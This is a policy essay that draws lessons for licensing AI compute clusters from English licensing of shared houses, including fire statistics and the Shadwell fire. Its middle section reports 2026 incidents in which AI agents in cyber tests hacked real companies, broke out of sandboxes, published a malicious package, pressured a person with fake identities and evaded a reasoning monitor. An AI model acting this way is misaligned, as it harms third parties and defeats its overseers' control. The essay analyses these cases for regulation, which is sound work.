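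No single company in the chain would notice every kind of incident. The landlord would notice a fire, the chip owner might see strange network traffic, and the developer is best placed to notice that its model has behaved dangerously. If only the licence holder has to report incidents, the other two must be required to tell the licence holder what they find. Otherwise all three should report directly to the same regulator.

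Singapore is trying to avoid duplicate reports under its two laws. Lee reports that where the laws have similar requirements for cybersecurity incidents, operators will deal mainly with IMDA, which will pass the information to the country's cybersecurity agency. Operators may later also have to notify users of disruptions.

#### The power switch

An emergency power-off switch cuts the electricity to a computer room, mainly to protect firefighters and staff from electrocution. It has to disconnect the backup batteries as well as the grid, or the machines will keep running. In a cluster, it could also stop a harmful program when the normal controls have failed.

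The switch stops only the machines it is wired to. It does not erase the model's weights from their drives, and a copy of the model in another building would keep running. It is still useful for stopping a training run that depends on one site. Developers regularly save their progress during training, so a mistaken shutdown would usually lose only the work since the last save.

Other customers could lose much more. Clark describes "co-location" data centres, where an operator rents space to customers. A single switch for one of these buildings could cut off a hospital's records along with the AI developer's chips. Separate switches for each hall would reduce this problem, much as a smoke alarm that sounds only in one bedsit avoids disturbing the rest of the house. The chip owner can also shut down selected servers remotely, and should try that first unless there is a fire or the owner has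 lost control of the network.

#### Naming a responsible company

The chip owner would usually be the best licence holder, because it controls or shares control of most of these systems. At Abilene that would probably be Oracle. But the chip owner may have no right to rebuild the landlord's battery room or inspect the developer's user accounts. If the licence made it responsible for the battery room and user accounts, it would have to negotiate those rights in its contracts, and a developer that rents most of the cluster would have considerable bargaining power.

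English housing law solves the same problem by placing duties on tenants through management regulations, since a licence cannot bind them without their consent. A cluster law could likewise require every customer to protect its passwords, follow reasonable security instructions and give the operator the information it needs to do its job. A developer would probably object to letting the operator see its code or weights, so the law would have to specify what the operator could inspect and what only the regulator could.

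Heim and colleagues also mention the option of making security a condition of a licence to buy specialised AI chips. The chip owner would then bear the duty even if it moved its machines to another building. The landlord would still need separate duties for fire and power.

### How often conditions would need updating

LACORS promised to keep its 2008 guidance under review. Luton Council's *Guide to fire safety in houses in multiple occupation* (2025), shared with the Hertfordshire authorities, says that nobody has significantly reviewed the LACORS guidance since and that it no longer reflects current technology or law. The local authorities revised their own guide in 2015, 2018, 2019 and 2025. The 2025 revision leaves out two new British standards from that year. International Fire and Safety Journal's *What's changed in fire risk assessment?* describes one of them, a code for assessing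 fire risk in housing, including HMOs.

Old fire guidance can still protect people because fire has not changed. A door that held back a fire for 30 minutes in 2008 should still do so if someone has maintained it. But a network can become less secure even if its equipment stays the same, because attackers get better tools.

In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, had broken into a simulated network with strong security controls without human help. Eight months earlier, it had reported the first success by any model against a small, weakly defended network. The institute had expected the harder test to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). The National Cyber Security Centre says organisations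 must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

A five-year licence that listed specific network defences in April 2026 could therefore have been out of date by December, with more than four years left to run. Licence conditions need different inspection timetables. An inspector might check walls and doors every few years and batteries every year. Network defences probably need a test at least every three months, and another whenever a much stronger hacking model appears.

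Singapore's codes of practice are easier to keep up to date because officials can change them without a new law. But the LACORS guidance was also easy to change, and it went eighteen years without a significant review. The law should therefore specify who must review each code and by what date.

A regulator could also require the operator to withstand a test attack by the strongest models available to the testers, so that the standard rises as attackers improve. An operator might then pass in March and fail in June without having changed anything. The regulator would need to allow time for repairs, and could meanwhile require the operator to slow its outside connections or move the most sensitive model weights off the network.

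## Which AI hazards leave the licensed building?

Fires in shared houses mostly harm the people inside, so a council can deal with most of the danger by making the building safe. But an AI model can harm people far from the cluster that trained it. Its owner can copy it to another site, a thief can steal it, and a customer can use it to act on computers in another country. How much a site licence can help depends on how the hazard leaves the site and whether the regulator acts before it does.

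### Stolen weights

A thief needs to get the model weights out of the building only once. Until then, it makes sense to regulate the building, because somebody there controls the doors, accounts and network connections. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes measures that a site licence could require of every operator. Starting in April 2026, the company reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also set its clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

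Anthropic made these changes after deciding that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. To make them, it temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. A competitor might prefer to keep building features, but a licence would require it to make similar changes.

After a theft, the regulator can fine the operator or close the cluster, but the thief still has a working copy of the model. The licence could at least require the operator to report any theft immediately, so that other organisations can prepare for attacks. New York's law does not require immediate reporting.

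Good security at a data centre does not contain a model if copies of its weights are already held elsewhere. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and about a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download.

### Openly released weights

A developer can also publish the weights on purpose. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with two models called gpt-oss, the smaller of which runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Before the release, OpenAI trained the larger model further to make it as capable as possible at biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version stayed below the level the company classes as high risk.

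That was a sensible test for an open model, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that retraining takes far less computation than the original training. A few rented chips may be enough to remove safeguards that the developer spent months adding, and no likely licensing threshold would cover a site that small.

A site licence could include an exit condition requiring the operator to keep a large new model's weights in the cluster until the developer had given the regulator the results of a test like OpenAI's. Where the developer rents its chips, a cloud company would be stopping its own customer from moving the weights out, so the law would have to give the company clear authority to do so.

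Once the weights are public, an exit condition has no further effect. The people who download them don't hold a licence, and the cluster that trained the model may already be training the next one. The condition also cannot stop a company from publishing a model it trained in another country.

### Small clusters and foreign clusters

Someone who has the weights needs only a few dozen chips to run them. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them can hold the trillion-weight model described earlier, which takes up two terabytes. Four ordinary eight-chip servers would leave some memory for the calculations and draw about 48 kilowatts, roughly a sixtieth of Singapore's 3-megawatt threshold.

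ControlAI's proposed threshold of about 100 chips would also miss these servers, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would cover them because its threshold is 16 chips. If the user stored each weight in half a byte, however, with some loss of accuracy, the file would shrink to 500 gigabytes and fit on a single server with eight chips, below the treaty's threshold.

A small site with 32 chips could still run around 50 copies of the model, each writing 30 tokens a second, which might be all a criminal group needs. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per weight, so the chips could produce about 1,600 tokens a second in total while running at a tenth of their top speed.

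*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that serving a model to hundreds of millions of people can eventually take several orders of magnitude more computation than training it. A site licence could therefore reach the clusters behind the services that most people use, and require their operators to keep records and cut off dangerous customers. The licence would be least likely to reach a small group that has its own copy of a model and wants to avoid attention.

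A domestic licence also does not apply to foreign clusters, whatever their size. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model similar to OpenAI's o1. People could use it through an app that stored their data in China, or download the weights. On 30 January Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Microsoft had put R1 on its own cloud service the day before, and anyone with a downloaded copy could keep using it.

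The Italian order was about privacy, but a safety regulator would have faced the same difficulty. Governments can restrict the services a foreign company offers their citizens, but such a rule governs the company or its product rather than the cluster. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones has proposed giving the British government emergency powers to shut down data centres. The government could use those powers to stop a model from running in Leeds, but the same model could keep running on a cluster in Texas.

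### A smaller model trained on a larger one's outputs

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, which stay in the original cluster. In a technique called distillation, the competitor sends the model thousands of questions and records the answers, often with the reasoning behind them. It then trains a smaller model to produce similar answers. The original model's answers leave the cluster in the same way as those sent to any other customer.

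Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues showed in *s1* (2025) how little computation this can take. They collected 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models, and used them to train an open model with 32 billion weights. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, about seven chip-hours. The trained model beat o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, on competition mathematics.

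The experiment is only a limited warning. Alibaba, the Chinese company that released the smaller model, had already put it through a far larger training run, and the 1,000 examples mostly taught it to make better use of abilities it already had. Skill at competition mathematics also doesn't show that the same method would transfer the ability to design a weapon. But the experiment does show that the last step of training can happen on two servers once somebody else has published a good starting model.

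The best time to interfere is while the competitor is collecting answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which would be unremarkable for a business customer, so detecting the campaign required comparing accounts.

A licence could require the operator to look for such patterns, but the developer that runs the service is better placed to detect distillation and should have that duty. Where the developer rents its chips, the cloud company deals with the developer and may know nothing about the people asking the questions. The customer checks that Heim and colleagues propose would not help, because they exclude people who only use a finished model. Once the smaller model exists, only a rule that applies to that model or its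 owner can govern it.

### Agents acting over the internet

An AI agent is a model connected to software that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results, which the model uses to write the next command. The commands can run on a computer in a different building from the chips that run the model. An agent can therefore break into a company's systems while its weights stay in a locked and well-run cluster.

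In 2026, several AI models attacked real organisations during safety tests. Developers run these tests before releasing a model to measure how well it can hack, usually with its safeguards against misuse switched off. In a typical test, the model has to find secret information on a fictional company's network.

| Developer of the model | Disclosed in 2026 | What the model reached | Internet connection |
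|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | None intended; the models broke out through an unknown software flaw |
| Anthropic | 30 July and 9 September | Real organisations' systems, in four incidents | Open by mistake |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, in tests by the AI Security Institute | 4 August | Real people and organisations | Open on purpose |
| Meta | 6 August | A company's online service | Open by mistake |
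| Google | 18 September | Three companies' systems | Open by mistake |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's first three cases of Claude breaking into real systems during tests. Anthropic found them after OpenAI's disclosure, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have had internet access. Claude had broken into real systems in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. In the most serious intrusion, it reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another case, Claude published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems ran it within about an hour, before the repository's security systems removed it.

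Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no others as serious.

#### The open connection

The same outside testing firm, Irregular, built the test environments in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the problem to a single test scenario, in which the firm had left internet access on by mistake and had given the fictional target a name that matched a real web address. However, Anthropic reports that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario.

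In either case, these disclosures are not independent evidence of how often test environments fail, because mistakes at one supplier exposed the models of three developers. One unprotected staircase endangers every tenant in a house in the same way.

Responsibility was also unclear. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner, and a source cited in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) said the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. A site licence could help because it names one person who must make sure the environment is sealed. Checking the seal is much easier than searching for a harmful run, since Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps in.

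In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is the best evidence for a site rule. It comes from the developer, but the logic is simple, because a model without an internet connection cannot reach a company online unless it first breaks out of its environment.

The rule would have to apply to the right site, though. According to Anthropic's July report, its tests ran on dedicated infrastructure, separate from its sensitive internal systems. An environment for running an agent's commands may need only ordinary computers, because the model can run elsewhere. A licence covering only large clusters of AI chips could miss that environment. The licence could close this gap by forbidding a cluster's operator from connecting an unreleased model to any unchecked test environment.

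Anthropic now asks for something similar from every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, those organisations should run hacking tests without internet access and verify the isolation before every evaluation. They should also tell the model which systems are off limits, monitor the test as it runs, and confirm that the task has a solution, because an agent is more likely to look elsewhere when it cannot finish the exercise. A licence could make the isolation and its verification compulsory site conditions. The other measures concern how people design and supervise a test, wherever it takes place.

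Isolation would not have solved the other two cases so easily. The AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access to measure the models' full capabilities. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* that one agent in those tests created fake online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code. A strict isolation rule would have prevented this by banning the test. In the OpenAI case, the models got out of an environment that was supposed to be sealed. A licence can require stronger isolation, but an inspector who finds no open connection cannot be sure that a capable model won't find a way through.

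#### The models' reasoning

Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, so in July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. By September it had changed its mind and identified two faults in the models themselves. The first was biased reasoning, in which a model discounted or misread evidence that its targets were real. The second was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish the task.

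The company based this on experiments with the test records. Researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious package, from points in the middle of its run and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A third, internal model stopped by itself after concluding that its target was real. It continued the attack in most of the reruns, so Anthropic thinks it may have stopped the first time by luck.

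Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google did not consider Gemini's behaviour misaligned, and that the model stopped after finding that the systems belonged to real companies. Google may be right, since its incidents were not identical to Anthropic's. But Anthropic also gave a reassuring explanation at first, then abandoned it after more detailed tests. Anthropic's internal model had stopped too, so a single good outcome is weak evidence that a model would stop next time.

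A site licence addresses this second problem only indirectly. It could require the operator to watch for dangerous behaviour and stop it, and Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught behaviour like this. But another Anthropic monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. Correcting the behaviour itself requires the developer to change how it trains the model.

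In Anthropic's simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The comparison is uncertain because the newer models took the action only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. But if the improvement is real, it will be present in every cluster that runs those models.

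#### Agents outside the laboratory

Developers can isolate a test from the internet, but customers buy agents partly to do work online. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less serious cases, some from the company's everyday use of Claude. For example, the model submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the practical effects minimal.

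*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. A regulator could impose the same restriction on tests at every licensed site. But applying it to customers' agents would prevent those agents from booking travel, checking prices or doing most of the other jobs people use them for.

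An agent running on a licensed cluster is still easier to stop than a stolen model, because the operator can switch it off. A licence condition on record-keeping can also help after an agent has acted, though it cannot take back data that the agent has copied. When Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents, it had contacted two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. They found out because Anthropic had kept records of the tests and searched them.

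### Model tests as a condition of the licence

Supporters of site licences could reply that the licence should cover the model too. It would bar the operator from running a large new model, or letting anyone copy it off the cluster, until the model had passed specified tests. English housing law offers some support, because a council can set conditions on what a licensed house contains as well as on how the landlord runs it. A model stored on a cluster's drives is arguably part of the cluster's contents.

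The holder of an HMO licence must keep the furniture in the house safe. But a sofa that catches fire easily is dangerous in any house, so regulations made in 1988 also require upholstered furniture sold for the home to resist a smouldering cigarette. The supplier's duty covers every sofa it sells, whether or not the sofa goes into a licensed house.

Whether the proposed condition is a facility-level or a model-level rule depends on whether the developer may still run the model elsewhere. Suppose a model fails its tests at a licensed cluster in Leeds, and the developer copies it to an unlicensed site with 32 chips in Manchester. If the developer may legally run it there, the condition is facility-level, and the developer can escape it by moving the file. If the law forbids the developer to run it anywhere, the country has a model-level rule, even if it wrote the rule into a site licence.

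The weaker form of the exit condition could be worth having. The largest models need large clusters for training, so for a time every copy may be in buildings that the regulator licenses. Before a training run starts, developers can estimate how much computation it will need, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out, so the regulator would know when to expect a model that needs testing. An exit condition would allow for that testing before the model leaves, and the delay could give other organisations time to strengthen their defences.

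But the licensing authority would then have to judge models as well as buildings. It would face the problems that Guha and colleagues raised about model licences, such as choosing the tests and deciding when an updated model counts as new. An inspector who knows about locks and power supplies would need specialist help to do this.

The 2026 incidents also show that good test results can miss serious problems. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and could not be solved within the permitted systems. It has since added one, but expects that other gaps remain.

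Testing also creates a danger. Every break-in in the table above happened during a model test, and the testers had often removed safeguards that ordinary customers could not switch off. A licence that required more of this testing would also need rules for the places where it happens, including small outside firms.

If one company owns the cluster, trains the model and runs the service, a government could list all its duties in a single document. But only the duties about the building, such as battery and lock requirements, should end when the company moves out.

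### The rule that reaches each hazard

| Hazard | Where it starts | Rule that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Fire or cooling failure | The building | Facility-level licence and fire law |
| Theft of model weights | Any site or account with access to a copy | Facility-level licence and developer-level security duty before the theft; criminal law afterwards |
| Openly released weights | The developer's decision to publish | Model-level rule before release, which an exit condition at the site can help enforce; no rule recovers the copies |
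| Harmful use on a small cluster | Wherever someone has the weights and a few servers | Criminal law against the user; a site licence only with a very low threshold |
| Service run from a foreign cluster | Another country | Developer-level rule for companies that serve domestic customers; agreements between governments |
| Smaller model trained on a larger one's outputs | The larger model's answers | Developer-level duty to detect mass collection; model-level rule for the new model |
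| Test environment wrongly connected to the internet | The test site, which may belong to an outside firm | Facility-level isolation rule that also covers small test sites |
| Agent that discounts evidence that its targets are real | The model's training | Model-level tests and a developer-level duty to correct, monitor and report the behaviour |

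## Has licensing made shared houses safer?

Licensing has probably made some shared houses safer, but nobody has shown how many fires or deaths it has prevented. Fire deaths in England were falling long before the Housing Act 2004 took effect, and the licence covered too few homes to explain much of the fall since. The main studies of licensing measured other things, such as antisocial behaviour.

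### What the evaluations measured

The government commissioned BRE, a building research organisation, to evaluate HMO licensing. National HMO Lobby's *Evidence on HMO Licensing presented to BRE* records that a baseline report on conditions before April 2006 came out in August 2007. BRE reported again in 2010, and a later UK government assessment used its estimate that 56,000 HMOs needed a licence. The Department for Communities and Local Government called licensing a success in 2017, but its summary of the benefits gave no figure for fires or injuries prevented.

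A before-and-after comparison of deaths would have been unreliable anyway, because the numbers are small and vary a lot from year to year. Hansard (1995) gives the Home Office's best estimates of fire deaths in multi-occupied houses in England and Wales as 44 in 1991, 76 in 1992 and 44 in 1993. Any safety law that took effect at the end of 1992 would have appeared to cut deaths by 42%.

The next official evaluation looked at selective licensing, under which a council can require a licence for every privately rented home in a chosen area, including those let to one family. *An Independent Review of the Use and Effectiveness of Selective Licensing* (Lawrence and Wilson, 2019) drew on earlier research, a survey of all English housing authorities and interviews with 30 councils. The survey had a response rate of 84%, according to London Property Licensing's *Independent selective licensing review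 recommends the introduction of a national landlord register* (2019). Property118's *Selective licensing* (2019) reports that the review found selective licensing effective "when implemented properly" and concluded that the government should keep it.

Much of that evidence came from councils, which design the schemes and have to defend them to landlords. The review did not compare licensed areas with similar unlicensed ones, and it did not estimate the effect on fires. CIH and CIEH's *A licence to rent*, a study of 20 councils by the professional bodies for housing and environmental health, supported the schemes but warned that tangible outcomes might take several years.

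#### The London study

*Impact of selective licensing schemes for private rental housing on mental health* (Petersen, Alexiou and colleagues, 2022) studied 921 small areas of London, each with about 1,700 people, where selective licensing began between 2012 and 2018. It matched each area with three others that had similar people and housing but no scheme, then compared how much each outcome changed. For example, if calls to the police about antisocial behaviour fell by 30% in the licensed areas and 18% in the others, only the extra 12 percentage points would count as an effect of licensing.

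| Outcome | Licensed areas in 2011 | Estimated effect after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Antisocial behaviour calls | 537 per 10,000 people | 15% lower |
| People with diagnosed depression | 3.5% | 12% lower |
| Antidepressant treatment | 13.1 days per person | 5.4% lower |
| Households about to move within a year | 5.2% | 26.5% higher |

The mental health results depend heavily on one borough, Newham, which started its scheme in 2012, when it was the centre of the London Olympics and the related building work. When the researchers excluded Newham, the five-year effect on their combined mental health index disappeared, although antisocial behaviour still fell by a similar amount.

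The extra house moves also make the results harder to interpret. If landlords sold up or raised rents, better-off people may have replaced the tenants the schemes were supposed to help. The researchers tried to check for this kind of problem using survey answers from 4,474 private renters in licensed areas, but the sample was too small to give a clear result.

Petersen and colleagues did not measure fires, and they had no adequate data on the physical condition of the homes. Their method would have had difficulty detecting a change in fires. The 921 licensed areas hold about a fifth of London's population, and the city has around 150 HMO fires a year, so those areas might have 30. A 15% reduction would mean four or five fewer fires a year. By comparison, London's total fell by 43 between 2015 and 2016 without any change in the national licensing rule.

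Serious incidents at compute clusters should be even rarer, so a regulator could wait decades for a clear trend. It would learn more from testing the protections, for example by recording how many sites pass a network isolation test before licensing starts and each year after that.

### Fires in licensed and unlicensed houses

London Fire Brigade's reply, *Freedom of Information request reference number* (2023), gives separate figures for licensed and unlicensed HMOs in London.

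| Fires in London | 2012 | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed HMOs | 46 | 63 | 116 |
| Unlicensed HMOs | 50 | 45 | 32 |
| HMOs, licence status unknown | 69 | 41 | 42 |
| All HMOs | 165 | 149 | 190 |
| All homes | 6,548 | 5,648 | 5,055 |

Fires in licensed HMOs more than doubled in ten years, but this doesn't mean that licensing failed, because many more houses had licences by 2022. The number grew because the national rule covered more houses from 2018 and councils added schemes of their own. By October 2024, 22 of the 33 London boroughs ran an additional licensing scheme, according to Camden Council's *Review of the current additional HMO licensing scheme*.

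The brigade's figures give the number of fires in licensed and unlicensed HMOs but not the number of houses in each group, so nobody can calculate the risk per house from them. Suppose a city has 10,000 HMOs, each with a 1% chance of a fire in any year. If the number with licences rises from 3,000 to 7,000, fires in licensed houses will rise from about 30 to 70 a year and fires in unlicensed ones will fall from about 70 to 30, even if no house becomes safer or more dangerous.

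Even a risk per house would not isolate the effect of the licence. Licensing applies to larger houses, which are more dangerous to begin with, and this makes licensed houses look worse. Careful landlords are more likely to apply than careless ones, which has the opposite effect. The share of HMO fires with unknown licence status also fell from 42% in 2012 to 22% in 2022, so some of the rise in fires recorded in licensed houses may just reflect better information.

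The number of fires is also a poor test of licensing, because a fire door can keep smoke out of the staircase even though it can't stop a pan from catching fire. London's crews recorded how the walls and doors performed in 1,083 HMO fires between 2012 and mid-2023. In 799, about three-quarters, the construction stopped or slowed the fire. In 85 the building had no such protection, and in 61 someone had left a fire door open or fitted it badly. If the brigade split these results by licence status, they would be better evidence about licensing than the number of fires.

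In a second reply, London Fire Brigade counted 439 deaths in home fires from 2012 to 2022, of which 14 were in HMOs. That is too few HMO deaths to break down further. Excluding 2017, the year of the Grenfell Tower fire, about 8 people died per 1,000 HMO fires, compared with 6 per 1,000 fires in all homes. With only 13 HMO deaths in those ten years, the difference could easily be chance.

The national records are less helpful than London's. The Home Office's figures for 1994 and 1995 did not reliably distinguish HMOs from other homes, as a minister told MPs (Hansard, 1997). Tang, Dean and colleagues analysed 400,236 fires in *Epidemiology of dwelling fires in England 2010-2023*, but they could sort the homes only into houses, flats and bungalows. Councils' impressions provide some evidence. In the consultation before the 2018 change, half of those who answered told the Department for Communities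 and Local Government that HMOs outside the national rule needed more enforcement action over hazards than licensed ones, although there were also far more HMOs outside the rule.

### Why fire deaths fell

*An in-depth review of fire-related fatalities and severe casualties in England* (Bartlett, Preston and Watts, 2023) reports that 251 people died in fires in the year to March 2019. The highest figure since records began in 1981 was 755. Deaths had already fallen to 454 in 2003–04, according to *Focus on trends in fires and fire-related fatalities* (Bryant and Preston, 2017), so about three-fifths of the fall came before mandatory HMO licensing.

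Licensing can't explain much of the remaining fall of 203 deaths a year, because until October 2018 the national rule covered only about 64,000 houses, or 0.3% of English homes. If each had been 16 times as dangerous as an ordinary home, the ratio that the housing department's research found for tall bedsit houses, they would have accounted for about 4% of fire deaths in the home, or roughly 16 a year. Preventing all of those deaths would explain 8% of that fall. Even if the houses were twice as dangerous, licensing could explain at most about 15%. The true share must be smaller, since people still die in licensed houses.

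Fire deaths in multi-occupied houses in the United Kingdom also fell before licensing, from 110 in 1987 to 48 in 1991, according to Hansard (1993). Injuries fell only slightly, from 1,404 to 1,321. These totals are lower than those campaigners quoted at the time, probably because they leave out flats and other buildings.

Several other changes affected far more homes than licensing did:

| Change | Evidence from Bryant and Preston |
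|---|---|
| Smoke alarms | 8% of households had one in 1988 and 93% in 2014–15 |
| Less smoking | Adult smokers fell from 27% in 2001 to 16% in 2016; fires from smoking materials fell by almost 40% between 2000–01 and 2015–16 |
| Safer furniture | Rules on fire-resistant furnishings probably helped, but little research has tested them |
| Less deep-frying | Chip pans caused 20% of accidental home fires in 1994 and 6% in 2016–17 |

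Smoking matters more for deaths than these figures suggest. Smoking materials started only 6% of accidental home fires in 2016–17, but those fires caused 36% of the deaths. Chip pan fires are common but rarely kill, so the decline in chip pan use probably saved fewer lives than the decline in smoking.

Bryant and Preston say the available data cannot show how much any one of these changes contributed to the fall. Smoke alarms and less smoking probably account for far more of it than licensing, because they changed most homes in the country. Bryant and Preston do not include licensing in their list of likely causes, though they say the list is incomplete. They do list the growing number of HMOs as something that may have increased fires.

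The evidence for fire services' home safety visits is better than the evidence for HMO licensing. Tang and colleagues cite a study that associated the visits in England with 13,670 fewer fires and 888 fewer non-fatal casualties a year. There is no comparable estimate for HMO licensing.

Licensing may still have made a difference inside the houses it covers. In 2015–16 only 84% of private renters had a working smoke alarm, the lowest share of any group. A council that requires alarms as a condition of a licence may save a life, but in the national figures this would appear as a benefit of smoke alarms, not of licensing.

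### Unlicensed houses and inspections

Licensing cannot protect tenants whose landlord never applies for a licence. In 2008, two years after licensing began, the housing department, then called Communities and Local Government, announced that more than three-quarters of HMO landlords had applied. If the same proportion held for the 56,000 houses in BRE's estimate, the landlords of up to 14,000 had not applied.

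More recent figures from Wales vary widely between councils. The Welsh Government estimates that councils knew about 81% of HMOs in March 2025. Cardiff and Swansea knew about 93% of theirs, but Denbighshire knew about only 16% of an estimated 1,352. Either Denbighshire has more than 1,100 shared houses that its council does not know about, or the estimate is badly wrong. Oxford City Council, whose scheme covers the whole city, says it is still finding unlicensed HMOs and that many of them are poorly managed.

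Other landlords avoid the licence legally. The National HMO Lobby told BRE in 2009 that a landlord could turn a five-bedroom house into a four-bedroom one, adjust the rents and lose little income. The Lobby had only anecdotal evidence, from a student housing organisation in Leeds.

Information on inspections is even poorer. Petersen and colleagues knew of no robust evaluation of how enforcement varied between London's schemes. In 2015 the housing department asked councils how many HMOs outside the national rule had faced enforcement action over hazards. North East Derbyshire said none, because it had acted only informally. Redbridge said 750 since 2010, and Blackpool said 2,500 without giving a period. The department could not work out an average from these answers. Without knowing how often councils inspect, researchers can't tell whether a disappointing result means that licensing doesn't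 work or that a council granted licences and never visited the houses.

### The Shadwell fire

Officials did visit 18 Maddocks House in Shadwell, east London, a two-bedroom flat in a five-storey block of former council housing. Sofina Begum had bought it in 2005, and by early 2023 she and her husband, Aminur Rahman, were letting it bed by bed, mostly to men from Bangladesh. Big Issue's *How the tragic death of a man in an overcrowded flat exposed* tells the story through one of them, Pritom Shahadat, who had come to London to study law. He paid £90 a week to share a bunk bed with another man. Seventeen men shared the flat and its one toilet, and some slept on the kitchen floor. Shahadat thinks there were 23 men at the worst point.

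The council, Tower Hamlets, had known about the overcrowding for a year and a half:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 August 2021 | Council officers enter with a warrant, find the flat overcrowded and give the landlord 18 months to reduce the numbers |
| September 2021 | The landlords apply for an HMO licence |
| February 2022 | The council receives another complaint, about a leak and overcrowding |
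| June 2022 | A formal complaint leads to an inspection by the council's housing management company |
| August 2022 | The council grants a licence for three people from two households |
| 18 November 2022 | A council director writes that a fire brigade visit had found the flat in poor condition "with multiple people living in it" |
| 5 March 2023 | The flat catches fire |

The licence must have come from the council's own additional scheme, because the national rule would not have covered a flat in a large purpose-built block, even with 23 people in it.

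Shahadat woke in the early hours to a noise like firecrackers and saw sparks coming from another tenant's delivery-bike battery, which was charging under his bed. One man threw a blanket over it. Another tried to fill a bucket, but the water pressure was too low. Smoke filled the room within seconds and the men ran outside, where they realised that Mizanur Rahman, a 41-year-old father of two, was still in the flat. Firefighters got him out, but he died in hospital four days later.

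In November 2023 the landlords pleaded guilty to nine offences under the Housing Act. According to Tower Hamlets Council's *Rogue landlords hit with hefty fines* (2025), these included overcrowding, breaching licence conditions, failing to carry out required inspections and having no valid gas safety certificate. Snaresbrook Crown Court sentenced them on 6 February 2025, almost two years after the fire. It fined Begum £10,000 and her husband £2,000, and confiscated £78,049 from her and £1.01 from him. With costs and surcharges, they had to pay about £94,850. The Big Issue estimates that the flat brought in around £100,000 a year.

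#### Too many people

The landlords kept at least 17 people in a flat licensed for three. Some tenants paid £500 a month. Three tenants at that rate would have brought in £18,000 a year, less than a fifth of the estimated income. The licence set the right limit but relied on the landlords to obey it, which would have lost them about £80,000 a year. The tenants were unlikely to report them, because some were afraid of Begum's sons and others feared losing their deposits.

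A cluster operator could exceed a licensed limit for the same reason, but the regulator would notice more easily because extra chips increase metered electricity use. In Shadwell, the main signs of extra tenants were cigarette ends in the corridor and a landlady carrying in large pans of food.

#### Inspections without action

Officials had found the overcrowding by August 2021. If the 18 months ran from the day of the warrant, the deadline passed about a month before the fire. The council had also received the fire brigade's warning at least 15 weeks before the fire. The council told the Big Issue that it had acted on complaints with the powers available to it.

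The Big Issue says the council could not have refused the licence because the landlords had no criminal convictions, but the Housing Act also allows refusal on other grounds, including incompetent management. Even so, a refusal would not have moved anyone out. Under the licence, the council could prosecute the landlords for housing more than three people, but they were charged only after someone had died. More inspections would not have helped unless somebody was required to act on the results by a fixed date.

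#### A hazard the tenants brought in

The battery was a separate problem. In *Mizanur Rahman*, the coroner Adam Smith (2023) found that the bike's owner had probably used a charger of the wrong voltage, which can make one cell overheat and set off the others, releasing toxic smoke very quickly. Somebody had also heavily modified the bike and added a second battery cage. Smith noted that faulty lithium-ion batteries had killed nine people nationally in about a year, and that no British or European standard controlled which e-bike batteries and chargers shops could sell. He asked the product safety regulator to act.

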